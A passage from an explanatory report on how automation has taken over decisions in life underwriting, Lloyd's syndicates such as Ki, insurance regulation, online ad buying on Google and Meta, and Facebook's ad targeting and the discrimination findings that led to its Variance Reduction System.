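| What full underwriting found | Share of holdouts | Assumed death rate (100% = as priced) | Effect on total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better class | 8% | 75% | −2 points |
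| The same class | 71% | 100% | 0 |
| Worse by up to two classes | 13% | 125% | +3.25 points |
| Worse by more than two classes | 3% | 200% | +3 points |
| An undisclosed smoker | 3% | 200% | +3 points |
| Someone to refuse or postpone | 2% | 600% | +10 points |
| Total | 100% | | about +17% |

More than half of the estimated slippage comes from the 2% of applicants whom full underwriting would have turned away. That share depends on Klein and Li's assumption, based on experience and judgement, that these applicants die at six times the expected rate. If they died at three times the expected rate, total slippage would fall to about 11%. Individual insurers' results ranged from 4% fewer deaths to 70% more.

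The largest set of results comes from Munich Re's *Mortality slippage study and monitoring best practices*, which covers more than 33,000 applicants to 30 programmes over 11 years. It estimates slippage at 12% from random holdouts and 15% from post-sale audits of customers' medical records. In four out of five cases, the closer review put the applicant in the same risk class as the original decision. Of the tobacco users in the samples, 40% had not disclosed their use.

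Holdouts probably understate the problem. Some applicants who lied withdraw when the insurer asks for a blood test, so they never appear in the results. Medical records can also reveal conditions that lab tests miss. In Klein and Li's survey, audits found less slippage than holdouts did, but only six insurers supplied audit results for 2022.

A holdout also deters dishonest answers, because applicants who expect an exam tend to answer more honestly. The Society of Actuaries (2019) calls this the sentinel effect. As more people learn that they may avoid the exam, the effect weakens and an accelerated programme can get worse even if its rules stay the same. Munich Re found that slippage was rising over time, and that more programmes were getting worse than better.

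Meanwhile, insurers were testing less. Klein and Li report that the average share of eligible applications held out fell from 8% in 2019 to 4% in 2022, though most of the fall came from one company. At least one other insurer stopped its holdouts because of the pandemic and restarted them in spring 2022. Munich Re advises insurers to check many cases at first, even all of them in a pilot, and then to check fewer as they become comfortable with the results. The rising slippage is a reason to be careful about checking fewer. In a December 2025 survey by Gen Re (2025), another reinsurer, 14% of 30 insurers used no such checks before or after the sale.

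Insurers accept some slippage. *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) treats it as a cost to weigh against extra sales or savings on exams. In the paper's example, a 35-year-old man buys $250,000 of cover for 20 years, and putting him in a top class instead of the standard one costs the insurer $69 in today's money. If an exam cost $100, the insurer would save money by skipping it even if it misclassified every such customer this way. With an older customer and a $2 million policy, the same mistake could cost far more than the exam.

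Better records may reduce the need for that trade-off. *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* describes a Munich Re study in which underwriters assessed more than 800 files with and without electronic health records. With the records, an accelerated programme could decide 79% of cases, up from 68%. The records also identified people who would otherwise have received an offer but should have been refused or referred to an underwriter. Munich Re sells services to insurers that run these programmes, so it has an interest in the result, but a fuller medical history is a plausible substitute for an exam.

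### Delegated authority at Lloyd's

Insurers at Lloyd's of London have long given underwriting authority to other firms. Lloyd's is a market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, insure risks that brokers bring to them. A syndicate can let an outside firm, known as a coverholder, accept customers on its behalf under a contract called a binding authority. *Delegated Underwriting*, a chapter of Lloyds: Law and Practice, reports 2,694 approved coverholders in July 2012 and says delegated business brought in about 28% of the market's premiums in 2011. *Delegated Authority*, a page by the LMA, the trade association for Lloyd's insurers, puts the share at over 33%.

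The contract limits what the coverholder may do. Lloyd's *Binding authority wordings* lists the terms the contract should include, among them the scope of the authority, the largest amount insured, the places covered and the total premium income. A contract might let a firm in Ohio insure restaurants in three states for up to $2 million each, at prices from an agreed table, until it has collected $10 million in premiums. If a restaurant needs $3 million of insurance, the firm has to refer the request to the syndicate.

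A credit cut-off does not limit how many people the system may approve. Under a premium limit, a coverholder that attracts many restaurants by charging them too little has to stop once it reaches the limit and go back to the syndicate, even if every policy is within the rules.

Coverholders report the policies they sell and the premiums they collect in regular lists called bordereaux, and the syndicates send in auditors. Under the standard audit template from LMA (2025), auditors summarize the contract's limits and check accounting, compliance, information security and customer outcomes. The accompanying guidance from LMA (2025) now lists any AI procedures the firm has among the documents for the auditor. Because reports and audits come after the coverholder has sold the policies, the contract's limits contain the damage in the meantime.

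Syndicates often share large risks. A lead underwriter negotiates the price and terms, and the others follow, each taking a share. The lead may also agree to later changes on the followers' behalf, but Lloyd's insists that this power be "clearly defined and limited".

### Ki

Ki is a Lloyd's syndicate that uses an algorithm to decide whether to take a share of a risk, and how much, on terms that a lead underwriter has set. Brokers enter the details of each risk on Ki's website. The insurer Brit launched Ki in 2020 with $500 million from Fairfax, a Canadian financial group, and the investment firm Blackstone. Ki became a separate company under Fairfax in January 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Brit outpaces Lloyd's on returns after Ki Financial separation*.

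The syndicate grew very fast and then slowed. It collected $834 million in premiums in 2022, its second full year, and $877 million in 2023, according to Ki Syndicate 1618's *Report and Accounts 2023*. In 2025 it collected $905.5 million, only 3% more than in 2023. Another $205.5 million went through Ki's platform to four other insurers, which Ki (2026) calls its capacity partners: Aspen, Beazley, QBE and Travelers. This brought the total to $1.11 billion.

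The usual measure of an insurer's results is its combined ratio, which is claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums. A ratio below 100% means an underwriting profit. Ki's ratio was 96.5% in 2022 and 89.7% in 2023, according to Insurance Insider's *Ki 1618 CoR improves to 89.7% in 2023 as GWP grows 5%*. It was 98.2% in 2024 and 95.7% in 2025, or 91.3% in 2025 without the one-off costs of becoming a separate company. In *Lloyd's market delivers strong full year performance* (2026), Lloyd's reported 87.6% for the whole market in 2025. Ki therefore made an underwriting profit in all four years, but its 2025 ratio was worse than that of the market as a whole.

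That comparison is weak evidence about the algorithm alone, because Ki insures a different mix of risks and is still spending heavily on technology. Its ratio improved to 88.2% in the first half of 2026, from 95.9% a year earlier (Mixides, 2026, *Ki reports 22% rise in adjusted profit for H1'26 and improved CoR*). Harder conditions may test Ki, since S&P Global (2026) noted in August that prices were falling in many of the lines that Lloyd's covers.

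Ki still depends most on human underwriters at other firms, who set the price and terms of every risk it joins. Brit is an approved lead for all of Ki's classes of business. A follower saves the cost of negotiating each contract but shares in any mistake the lead makes. Ki's method needs enough other insurers to keep employing people who can price an unusual risk. Ki has automated the decision to join a deal, but one person, its active underwriter, is responsible at Lloyd's for all the business the syndicate accepts. Reinsurance News' *Ki adds Helen Rios as Active Underwriter for Syndicate 1618* reports that Rios, who had run Ki's casualty underwriting since 2020, would take the post in March 2026, subject to regulators' approval.

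### American rules on insurers' algorithms

American states regulate insurance, and they have worried more about algorithms discriminating than about insurers' losses. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using algorithms, predictive models or outside consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. The state then began writing detailed rules for one type of insurance at a time. Since November 2023, life insurers that use such data or models have had to document them, make their boards responsible for overseeing them and report regularly to the state. In October 2025, Colorado extended these rules to car and health insurers.

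Colorado proposed a test for life insurers in 2023. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, since it normally does not ask. If, for example, it approved 80% of White applicants and 74% of Black applicants, the gap would exceed the proposed threshold of five percentage points, and the insurer would have to find out which data caused it. Colorado had not finalized the proposal by late 2025.

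Most states have taken a lighter approach. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin for states to issue to their insurers. The bulletin states that existing laws against unfair practices apply to decisions made with AI. It calls for a written programme to manage the risks, including those from purchased software, and states that regulators may ask to see the records. About half the states had adopted it by late 2025, and in 2026 a group of states began testing a common set of questions for examining insurers' AI.

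Neither Colorado's rules for life insurers nor the bulletin requires a person to approve a policy. The laws that do require a person apply to claims, which insurers decide after selling the policy. In health insurance, those decisions include whether a treatment is medically necessary, and two cases in 2023 drew attention to how insurers made them. ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments and applied only after patients had been treated. Later that year, families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used a faulty algorithm to cut off elderly patients' nursing care. The company denied this.

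Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care as not medically necessary. Software may assist, but it must take the patient's own medical history into account. Texas passed a similar restriction in 2025. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, goes further by requiring the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement. The Cigna case had raised this issue because doctors there had signed the rejections. An insurer can still let software approve care without human review.

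## Automated buying of advertising

One bad decision can cost a life insurer money for decades, while an online ad usually costs a few cents or less each time it appears. But an advertiser may buy millions of appearances. At $10 per thousand, a $100,000 budget buys ten million, and a person who spent one second approving each would need about 2,800 hours. Advertisers therefore never approved appearances one at a time. They decided where an ad would run, who should see it, what to pay, what it would look like and how much to spend in total. In the most automated campaigns, software owned by the company that sells the ads now makes all of these decisions except how much to spend in total.

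The table lists the main ways of buying online ads and who decides what under each. The advertiser sets the total budget in every case.

| Way of buying | Site | Person | Price | Wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated order, from 1994 | Advertiser | Whoever visits the site | Both sides agree it | Advertiser |
| Search auction, from 1998 | The search engine's own pages | Advertiser, by choosing search words | Auction, up to the advertiser's limit | Advertiser |
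| Bidding towards a target, from 2007 | Advertiser | Advertiser | Platform | Advertiser |
| Real-time bidding, from about 2009 | Bidding software, within the advertiser's limits | Bidding software | Bidding software | Advertiser |
| Performance Max and Advantage+, from 2021–22 | Platform | Platform | Platform | Platform, mostly from the advertiser's material |

### From orders to auctions

In 1994 the online magazine HotWired sold some of the first web banner ads much as print magazines sell pages. A buyer and a salesperson agreed on the number of appearances, the price per thousand and the dates, then signed an order.

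Search engines replaced the negotiated price with an auction. From 1998 GoTo.com let advertisers bid for a place beside the results for particular search words, and charged them only when someone clicked. In 2002 Google began to rank pay-per-click ads by the bid multiplied by how often it expected people to click. If one shop bids $1.00 and 2% of searchers click on its ad, while another bids $0.60 and 5% click, a thousand searches would bring Google up to $20 from the first shop and up to $30 from the second. The second shop gets the top place and pays only what it needs to stay there, which is $0.40 a click. People still chose the search words and the highest price they would pay, but who won now also depended on Google's prediction of clicks.

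Real-time bidding, which spread from about 2009, brought auctions to ordinary websites. When someone opens a page, an exchange sends details of the page and the visitor to many advertisers' bidding software, which has about a tenth of a second to reply. The winning ad appears as the page loads. Each bid is for one visitor on one page, so the software chooses both the person and the site. A bank that wants to reach a financial newspaper's readers can do so for less when they later visit a recipe site, so its ads may appear on hundreds of thousands of sites that nobody at the bank has looked at.

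According to industry estimates, software handled more than half of US spending on display ads (banners and videos, not search ads) by about 2015 and roughly 90% by the early 2020s. These figures include deals in which software only carries out a purchase at a negotiated price, so the share spent through open auctions is smaller.

### The YouTube boycott of 2017

On YouTube, advertisers usually chose a type of viewer and Google's software chose the videos. On 9 February 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for Mercedes-Benz, the supermarket Waitrose and the charity Marie Curie were running on hate groups' videos and helping to fund the groups. More than 250 advertisers joined the boycott that followed, according to Streaming Media's *YouTube Responds to Advertiser Pullout*. The British government suspended its YouTube ads. Google apologized on 20 March, as Marks & Spencer and HSBC also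 pulled out, according to Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017).

Google first gave advertisers more control. Its chief business officer announced in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (Schindler, 2017) that ads would by default avoid potentially objectionable content unless the brand opted in. Advertisers would be able to exclude a site or channel from all their campaigns at once. Google also promised to hire significant numbers of people to review questionable content and to settle complaints within hours.

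In January 2018, YouTube brought back human sign-off for Google Preferred, a selection from the most popular 5% of its channels on which brands paid extra to advertise. People would watch every second of these videos, and new ones could not carry the premium ads until a person had approved them, according to *YouTube Subjecting All 'Preferred' Content to Human Review* (Nicas, 2018). YouTube could not feasibly do this for the whole site. Users were uploading 400 hours of video a minute, or 576,000 hours a day, which would take 72,000 people on eight-hour shifts to watch.

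For all other channels, YouTube tightened a knockout rule, requiring 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing to carry ads instead of 10,000 total views. Fortune's *YouTube Has a New Tool in Its Quest to Please Advertisers* (2018) reported that 99% of the channels that lost their ads had earned less than $100 from them in the previous year. Google (2018) said the remaining channels accounted for more than 95% of YouTube's reach for advertisers, so the rule cost the company little.

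Ingram (2017), in *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million*, reported that Nomura expected the boycott to cost YouTube up to 7.5% of its annual revenue, while RBC Capital Markets expected a minimal effect. RBC was closer in the long run, as Google's parent company, Alphabet, later disclosed that YouTube's ad revenue grew from about $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018.

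### Chase's list of approved sites

JPMorgan Chase pulled its ads from YouTube during the boycott and also checked where its other ads were running. They had appeared on about 400,000 websites in one month. Its chief marketing officer, Kristin Lemkau, told The New York Times that only about 12,000 of those sites had produced any activity beyond showing the ad, such as a click. An intern opened each of the 12,000 and found about 7,000 unsuitable, which left 5,000 for the bank to approve. At one minute per site, the check would have taken about 200 hours.

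Lemkau reported little change in the cost or visibility of the ads, according to Marketing Dive, so the 395,000 sites Chase dropped had apparently not been making its advertising cheaper or easier to see. But the cut was only days old, and neither measure shows whether the bank opened as many new accounts. Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March* reported that six months later Chase was advertising on about 10,000 sites, 2.5% of the original number.

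People at Chase went back to deciding which sites could carry its ads, but software still chose the visitor and the price for each appearance. The bank could do this because the exchanges let buyers specify which sites to accept.

### Bidding towards a target

Automation has gone further in the decision about price. A bidder uses its prediction to decide how much to offer, rather than to say yes or no as a lender does. If an advertiser will pay up to $30 for a sale, and 2% of the people who click on its ad go on to buy, a click is worth 2% of $30, or $0.60. A click from someone with a 5% chance of buying is worth $1.50, and one from someone with a 0.5% chance is worth $0.15. If one viewer in a hundred clicks, showing the ad once to someone in the 2% group is worth 0.6 cents, or $6 per thousand appearances.

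An advertiser that sets its own bids has to do this calculation for broad groups, such as everyone who searches for "running shoes". In 2007 Google introduced the Conversion Optimizer, which did it separately for each auction. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a sale, and Google estimated each searcher's chance of buying and bid accordingly. Google now calls this kind of bidding Smart Bidding and has said that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bids, though that figure doesn't show what share of ad spending is automated.

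When an advertiser switches from "bid $0.60 for this click" to "get me sales at $30", the platform takes over the decision on each bid. It predicts the chance of a sale, places the bid, runs the auction, collects the money and reports how many sales resulted. Suppose it predicts that 2% of the people who click will buy, but only 1% do. A thousand clicks at $0.60 still cost $600, but they bring ten sales instead of 20, at $60 each. The advertiser discovers this only after spending the money. The platform has reason to correct the error, because disappointed advertisers leave, but it has already earned the full $600.

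Accurate predictions do not remove the conflict of interest between the platform and the advertiser, because the target is usually an average cost per sale. Suppose the target is $30, and the system could get 100 sales at $20 each and another 50 at $50 each by bidding more aggressively. All 150 would cost $4,500, or $30 a sale, which meets the target. If a sale is worth $30 to the advertiser, buying only the first 100 leaves a profit of $1,000, while buying all 150 leaves none. The platform, however, takes in $4,500 instead of $2,000. An advertiser can avoid this by limiting every bid or setting a lower target, but has to know about the problem first.

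The platforms also control the auction rules. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and found that it had been able to raise the price of text ads by adjusting its auctions.

### Performance Max and Advantage+

Google's Performance Max, which became generally available in November 2021, automates most of the remaining choices. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some text, images and videos. Google's software decides how to divide the money among search results, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other websites, and which text and pictures to show together. At first advertisers could see little about where their money went. In 2025 Google returned some control, letting them block particular search words from a campaign and see results for each channel.

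Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a further reason to automate after Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people in April 2021. Meta could no longer follow most iPhone users from an ad to a purchase, and estimating which ads had led to purchases took more data than any single advertiser had. Meta responded with Advantage+, its automated advertising tools, and launched the campaigns for online shops in August 2022.

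According to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), an advertiser using Advantage+ must let Meta choose the audience, place the ad anywhere on its apps and partner sites, and move the budget around within the campaign. A campaign that excludes even one placement loses its Advantage+ status. Advertisers can still describe an audience, but Meta treats only location and minimum age as firm limits and the rest as suggestions. Meta offers four ways to bid: a cap on the cost per sale, a cap on each bid, a minimum return on spending, or no cap. It recommends no cap, which leaves the budget as the only limit on what the advertiser pays.

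Advantage+ brought in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta's ad revenue in that quarter was $59.4 billion, so Advantage+ accounted for a little under a third of it. The share had hardly changed since late 2025, when the annual rate was $60 billion and Meta's ad revenue for the year was $196.2 billion. The rest includes campaigns whose buyers kept control of one of the decisions, and campaigns that cannot qualify because they aim at something other than sales, app installs or sales leads.

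Meta has meanwhile been removing the controls that kept other campaigns manual. In January 2025 it stopped letting advertisers exclude people by detailed characteristics such as interests. Online shops can also no longer cap how much of their budget goes to existing customers. In August 2026, *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that advertisers would soon be unable to exclude particular placements or apps, though Meta had given no date. A brand would then have fewer ways to do on Meta's apps what Chase did on the open web.

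### Sales that would have happened anyway

Meta supports its case for Advantage+ mostly with its own tests. When it launched the shopping campaigns, it cited 15 experiments in which the new campaigns cost 12% less per purchase than advertisers' usual ones. It justified dropping the detailed exclusions by saying that ads performed 22% better without them. It also reported an average of $4.13 in revenue per dollar spent, but PPC Land (2026) pointed out that this average combines more than a million campaigns in very different businesses.

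Cost per purchase can mislead even when purchases are counted correctly, because some buyers would have bought without seeing the ad. Suppose an advertiser spends $10,000 on ads to 100,000 people, and 500 of them buy. The platform reports a cost of $20 a sale. The advertiser also chose another 100,000 people at random and left them out of the campaign, and 350 of them buy. The ads therefore produced about 150 extra sales, at $67 each, and an advertiser that could afford only $30 a sale has lost money. An automated system that aims for the most reported sales may make this worse, since the people most likely to buy after seeing an ad include those who had already decided to.

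Experiments with such holdout groups have shown that some ads have much less effect than they appear to. eBay used software to bid on millions of search terms. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) found that when eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name, almost everyone who would have clicked on one reached the site through the free results instead. eBay also switched off its other search ads in a random selection of US regions, and sales barely changed. The ads did bring in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on reaching regular ones. Brett Gordon and colleagues (2019) compared the results of 15 randomized experiments on Facebook with estimates from the usual methods that don't use a holdout group. Those estimates were often wrong, and mostly too high.

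Both studies test whether ads work, not whether software buys them better than people do. Few independent holdout tests compare Performance Max or Advantage+ with manual campaigns. Meta has given one properly measured example, though it chose the example itself. After an Indian clothing brand switched to Advantage+, its purchases rose by 13% more than they otherwise would have. Meta has also begun to let advertisers aim for the extra sales that ads cause instead of total sales. Within seven months, that option was bringing in money at a rate of several billion dollars a year, according to PPC Land, which suggests that many advertisers understand the difference between the two.

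### Budgets spent in hours

An advertiser that cannot judge individual bids depends on the limits it sets. According to AdExchanger, many buyers on Meta set a daily budget far above what they expect to spend, so that the campaign does not stop while it is doing well, and rely on a cost cap to hold spending down. A shop that normally spends $1,000 a day might set a budget of $10,000. Meta's system may exceed a daily budget by up to 25%, so if the cost cap fails, the shop can lose $12,500 in a day.

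Meta's spending caps failed for some accounts on 23 April 2023. One online shop's $13,000 budget was spent in three hours with no results, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. Refunds started on 12 May, but smaller advertisers complained that theirs were slower, and nobody could explain why some businesses got more back than others.

Advantage+ overspent again on 14 February 2024, when it used about 75% of the daily budgets of two clients of RC Williams, who runs a marketing agency in Philadelphia, in under a couple of hours. Showing the ads a thousand times cost roughly $250 instead of less than $28, and the ads earned almost nothing. The Verge's *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024) reported that his campaigns kept overspending and ignoring their cost caps for weeks. Meta admitted to a fault on the first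 day without explaining it, and took almost a month to refund the agency. In April it said that it had fixed "a few technical issues" and that its system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers.

Nobody outside Meta knows how widespread the faults were, since the reports come from buyers who noticed a problem and contacted a journalist. Buyers were still reporting faults that September, when six of them told Marketing Brew (2024) that Meta's tools were buggy. Some had come to expect trouble as often as every other week, and one estimated that a single incident had cost a client a high five-figure sum. Meta's ad revenue had grown by 27% in the first quarter.

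Williams's agency went back to setting up campaigns by hand, which added 10 to 20 minutes per campaign. Another agency, Node Media, did the same for a couple of clients. Few credit or insurance businesses could go back so easily, but the agencies relied on manual settings that Meta has since been removing.

### Wording, images and the end-of-2026 goal

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to let brands create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026. According to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, an advertiser would supply a product image or web address and a budget. Meta's AI would then produce the pictures, video and text, choose the audience and suggest how much to spend.

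By early December 2026 Meta does not appear to have declared the goal met, though most of the parts exist. Advantage+ already handles audience, placement and price. In June Meta introduced an "end-to-end creative" tool for creating, testing and launching campaigns (EMARKETER, *Meta's AI push at Cannes Lions highlights social's automation race*, 2026). In October it added a studio for making different versions of a video (MediaPost, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*, 2026). More than 9 million small businesses now use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads. People can still write the ad and start the campaign, but they no longer have to do much of the work in between.

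Agencies have also complained that Meta's AI tool Advantage+ added links, translations and AI-made images they never opted into, and one agency, Exverus, took live ads down (Rijo 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*). A Business Insider investigation found meaningless text, mangled limbs and products that no longer looked like the real ones, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*.

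Since 30 October 2026, Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for what its AI does to their ads, so Meta has the authority to change an ad but the advertiser is liable for the result. By contrast, China's 30% rule left lending platforms with a share of the losses.

Advertisers can switch some features off, but only if they notice them. On 28 October Meta was due to turn on product pages inside its apps for ads already running, unless the advertiser opted out. Rijo (2026), in *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28*, reports that Meta justified the change with its own test on 117,700 advertisers, which showed 3% more conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants).

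### What advertisers can still check

Advertisers on Meta's platforms still choose the goal, the total budget, the country and the material they supply, and they can set a price limit if they decline the recommended option. They can also see spending, ad appearances and returns by age, gender and platform, according to the instructions for Meta's ad software (Meta, 2026). These figures are totals for groups, so advertisers can't use them to find out why the system valued a particular person at $0.60. The best independent checks are the advertiser's own sales records and a holdout group of people who aren't shown the ads, though small businesses rarely have enough sales to get a clear result from a holdout.

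Many small businesses pay a firm to buy Meta ads for them, which adds another party whose choices they can't see. From 3 February 2027, if a client asks, such a firm must disclose how much it spent on Meta ads, separately from its own fees, and how it charges. It must also disclose the campaign's settings, its results or both, using Meta's own terms (Medina, 2026, *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions*). A restaurant that pays a firm $2,000 a month could then find out, for example, that only $1,200 went on ads. If Meta suspects that a firm is breaking the rule, Meta may give the client the information itself, but only on request.

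## Automated approval and targeting of ads at Facebook

Advertisers gradually handed over control of their bids and audiences, but the platform made some decisions from the start. Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, decides whether an ad may run, which categories of people an advertiser can choose from, and which of those people see it. Software makes nearly all of these decisions. Its mistakes mostly affect users, who have no part in the sale and aren't notified when the software never shows them a job ad.

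Older publishers kept people in the approval process. ProPublica's October 2016 investigation *Facebook Is Letting Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* describes how The New York Times handled housing ads. Software highlighted possible code words such as "near churches", and a person reviewed the ad before it could run. If an ad's photos showed too many white people, the newspaper called the advertiser and asked for new photos.

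Facebook sold ads through a website where anyone with a payment card could set up a campaign in minutes, and by April 2017 it had more than 5 million advertisers. If each had submitted ten new ads a week and a reviewer had spent one minute on each ad, the work would have taken about 21,000 full-time staff. Facebook employed about 25,000 people at the end of that year. Review by hand would also have slowed advertisers who were used to an answer within minutes. The Times's method checked an ad's words and pictures, but Facebook advertisers could also discriminate through the audience settings, which readers never saw.

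### Excluding people by race

ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing category and excluded people with an "affinity" for African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanics. Facebook inferred these affinities from the pages and posts users liked, without asking their race. The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing ads that indicate a preference based on race, religion, disability and several other characteristics.

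Two weeks later Facebook said it would stop advertisers from using ethnicity to target or hide ads for housing, jobs or credit, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). In February 2017 it promised stronger enforcement. That November ProPublica repeated its test and bought dozens of rental ads that excluded African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps, as Benton Institute's *Facebook (Still) Letting Housing Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* recounts. The rule against ethnic filters did little while it relied on software to recognize each rental ad as housing, and while advertisers could use an interest in wheelchair ramps as a proxy for disability.

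### The antisemitic categories

In September 2017 ProPublica found that Facebook also offered audiences such as "Jew hater", which together contained almost 2,300 people. An algorithm, not an employee, had created these categories from what users entered in their profiles as their field of study, school, job title or employer.

Groups such as "Jew hater" were too small for an ad on their own, so ProPublica's reporters added others, including people who had listed the Nazi Party as their employer. St. Louis Jewish Light's *Facebook listed 'Jew-hater' as category for advertisers* reports that Facebook's system also suggested adding people interested in the "Second Amendment", the constitutional right to bear arms. ProPublica paid $30 for three promoted posts, which reached 5,897 people. According to ProPublica's *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach 'Jew Haters'*, Facebook approved all three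 within 15 minutes.

Facebook deleted the categories, and when that did not solve the problem, it switched off all four profile fields as targeting options. It removed more than 3 million terms, according to the company's own account, *Self-Reported Targeting* (Dunn, 2017). Staff then reviewed the most common ones by hand and restored about 5,000, such as "nurse". Facebook also promised that people would review new targeting options before advertisers could use them. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, called the episode "a fail on our part" but did not say how many reviewers Facebook would add, according to *Facebook Looks to Curtail Ads Targeting Users Interested in Anti-Semitic Topics* (Seetharaman, 2017).

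This reversal required little human work. A person who approves the category "nurse" approves it for every ad that uses it, so Facebook needed about 5,000 decisions instead of millions.

Reviewing ads took far more people. In October 2017, after finding that a Russian group had bought about 3,000 divisive ads, Facebook said it would add more than 1,000 ad reviewers within a year. It soon promised to double its safety and security staff to 20,000 by the end of 2018, but that total included people who worked on posts, fake accounts and security. Associated Press' *Facebook begins 'human review' of potentially sensitive ads* (2017) reported that people would check ads that targeted certain groups and dealt with politics, religion, ethnicity or social issues, and that Facebook had warned advertisers of delays. At a minute an ad, 1,000 reviewers could check 2.4 million ads a week, about 5% of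 the 50 million in the example above.

### Identical settings, different viewers

A reviewer can check an ad and the audience its buyer chose, but not who will see the ad, because Facebook decides that afterwards, one auction at a time. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether this step could discriminate even when the advertiser did not. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, running the ads in each comparison at the same time with the same audience and budget.

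Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. Facebook did report viewers' locations, which the researchers used to infer their race. About 10% of deliveries fell outside these areas and could not be classified.

The table gives some of the most lopsided results for job ads.

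| Job advertised | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |
| Janitor | over 65% women, over 75% Black |

Some housing ads went to audiences that were more than 72% Black and others to audiences that were 51% Black. The researchers studied only their own ads, which they had set to attract clicks, so the results do not show how skewed job and housing ads were in general.

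The auction explains how this could happen. Facebook ranked ads much as Google did, by the bid and the predicted response, and added a score for the ad's quality. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 a click, and the software predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, a thousand appearances are worth $20 if the viewers are men and $10 if they are women. If rival ads are worth $15 per thousand appearances, the ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. In practice the value of rival ads varies, so the result is usually a skew, not complete exclusion.

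Facebook's software evidently classified the images itself, so its predictions did not depend on how users had reacted to the ad. The researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank square but the image data remained in the file. When the ads targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for stereotypically male pictures and about 45% men for stereotypically female ones, whether or not the pictures were visible. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours, and the audiences also swapped within an hour.

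An ad's budget also affected who saw it. The audience for the same ad was more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one, probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women. A small employer could therefore reach mostly men just because its budget was small.

### The 2019 charge and the 2022 settlement

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act through both its targeting tools and its delivery of ads. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the delivery system discriminated. Ali and colleagues published their results days later.

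That same month Facebook settled separate lawsuits by civil rights groups, agreeing to end targeting by age, gender and ZIP code for housing, job and credit ads. It also changed its "lookalike" tool, which finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, and called the new version Special Ad Audiences. An outside audit found that the new version was still biased, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

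HUD's case passed to the Justice Department, which sued Meta and settled with it in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to pay a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. That was about half a minute of its revenue that year. Meta also agreed to build a system that would correct the delivery of housing ads, which cost more than the penalty. It called this the Variance Reduction System and chose to apply it to job and credit ads as well (Meta, 2023).

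### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did.

1. The advertiser declares that the ad is for housing, a job or credit. Meta also looks for ads that should carry the label and refuses to run them without it.
2. Meta estimates the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's settings and saw at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. Each group's eligible share is its share of all the ads those users saw, so heavy users count for more.
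3. Once the ad is running, Meta measures each group's share of its appearances. Users state their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surname and ZIP code.
4. It adds up the gaps between the eligible and actual shares and halves the total. The result is the variance.
5. A machine-learning model raises or lowers the ad's bids to shrink the variance, and the system measures again.

Here is an invented ad for apartments.

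| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Actual share | 35% | 20% | 37% | 8% |
| Gap | 15 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

The gaps add up to 30 points, and the variance is half that, or 15%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 15 of every 100 appearances from Black viewers to White and other viewers. The correction can move appearances toward or away from any group, since its purpose is to match the eligible audience.

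In the auction example, multiplying the bid by 0.7 for men would cut the ad's value to $14, and the ad would lose to its $15 rivals. Multiplying the bid by 1.6 for women would raise the value to $16, and the ad would win. The real model uses only a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance to predict whether a higher or lower bid would reduce that variance. It never receives the viewer's race or gender.

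No person approves any of this. The settlement limited the pattern of results and left each appearance to software.

### What the compliance checks found

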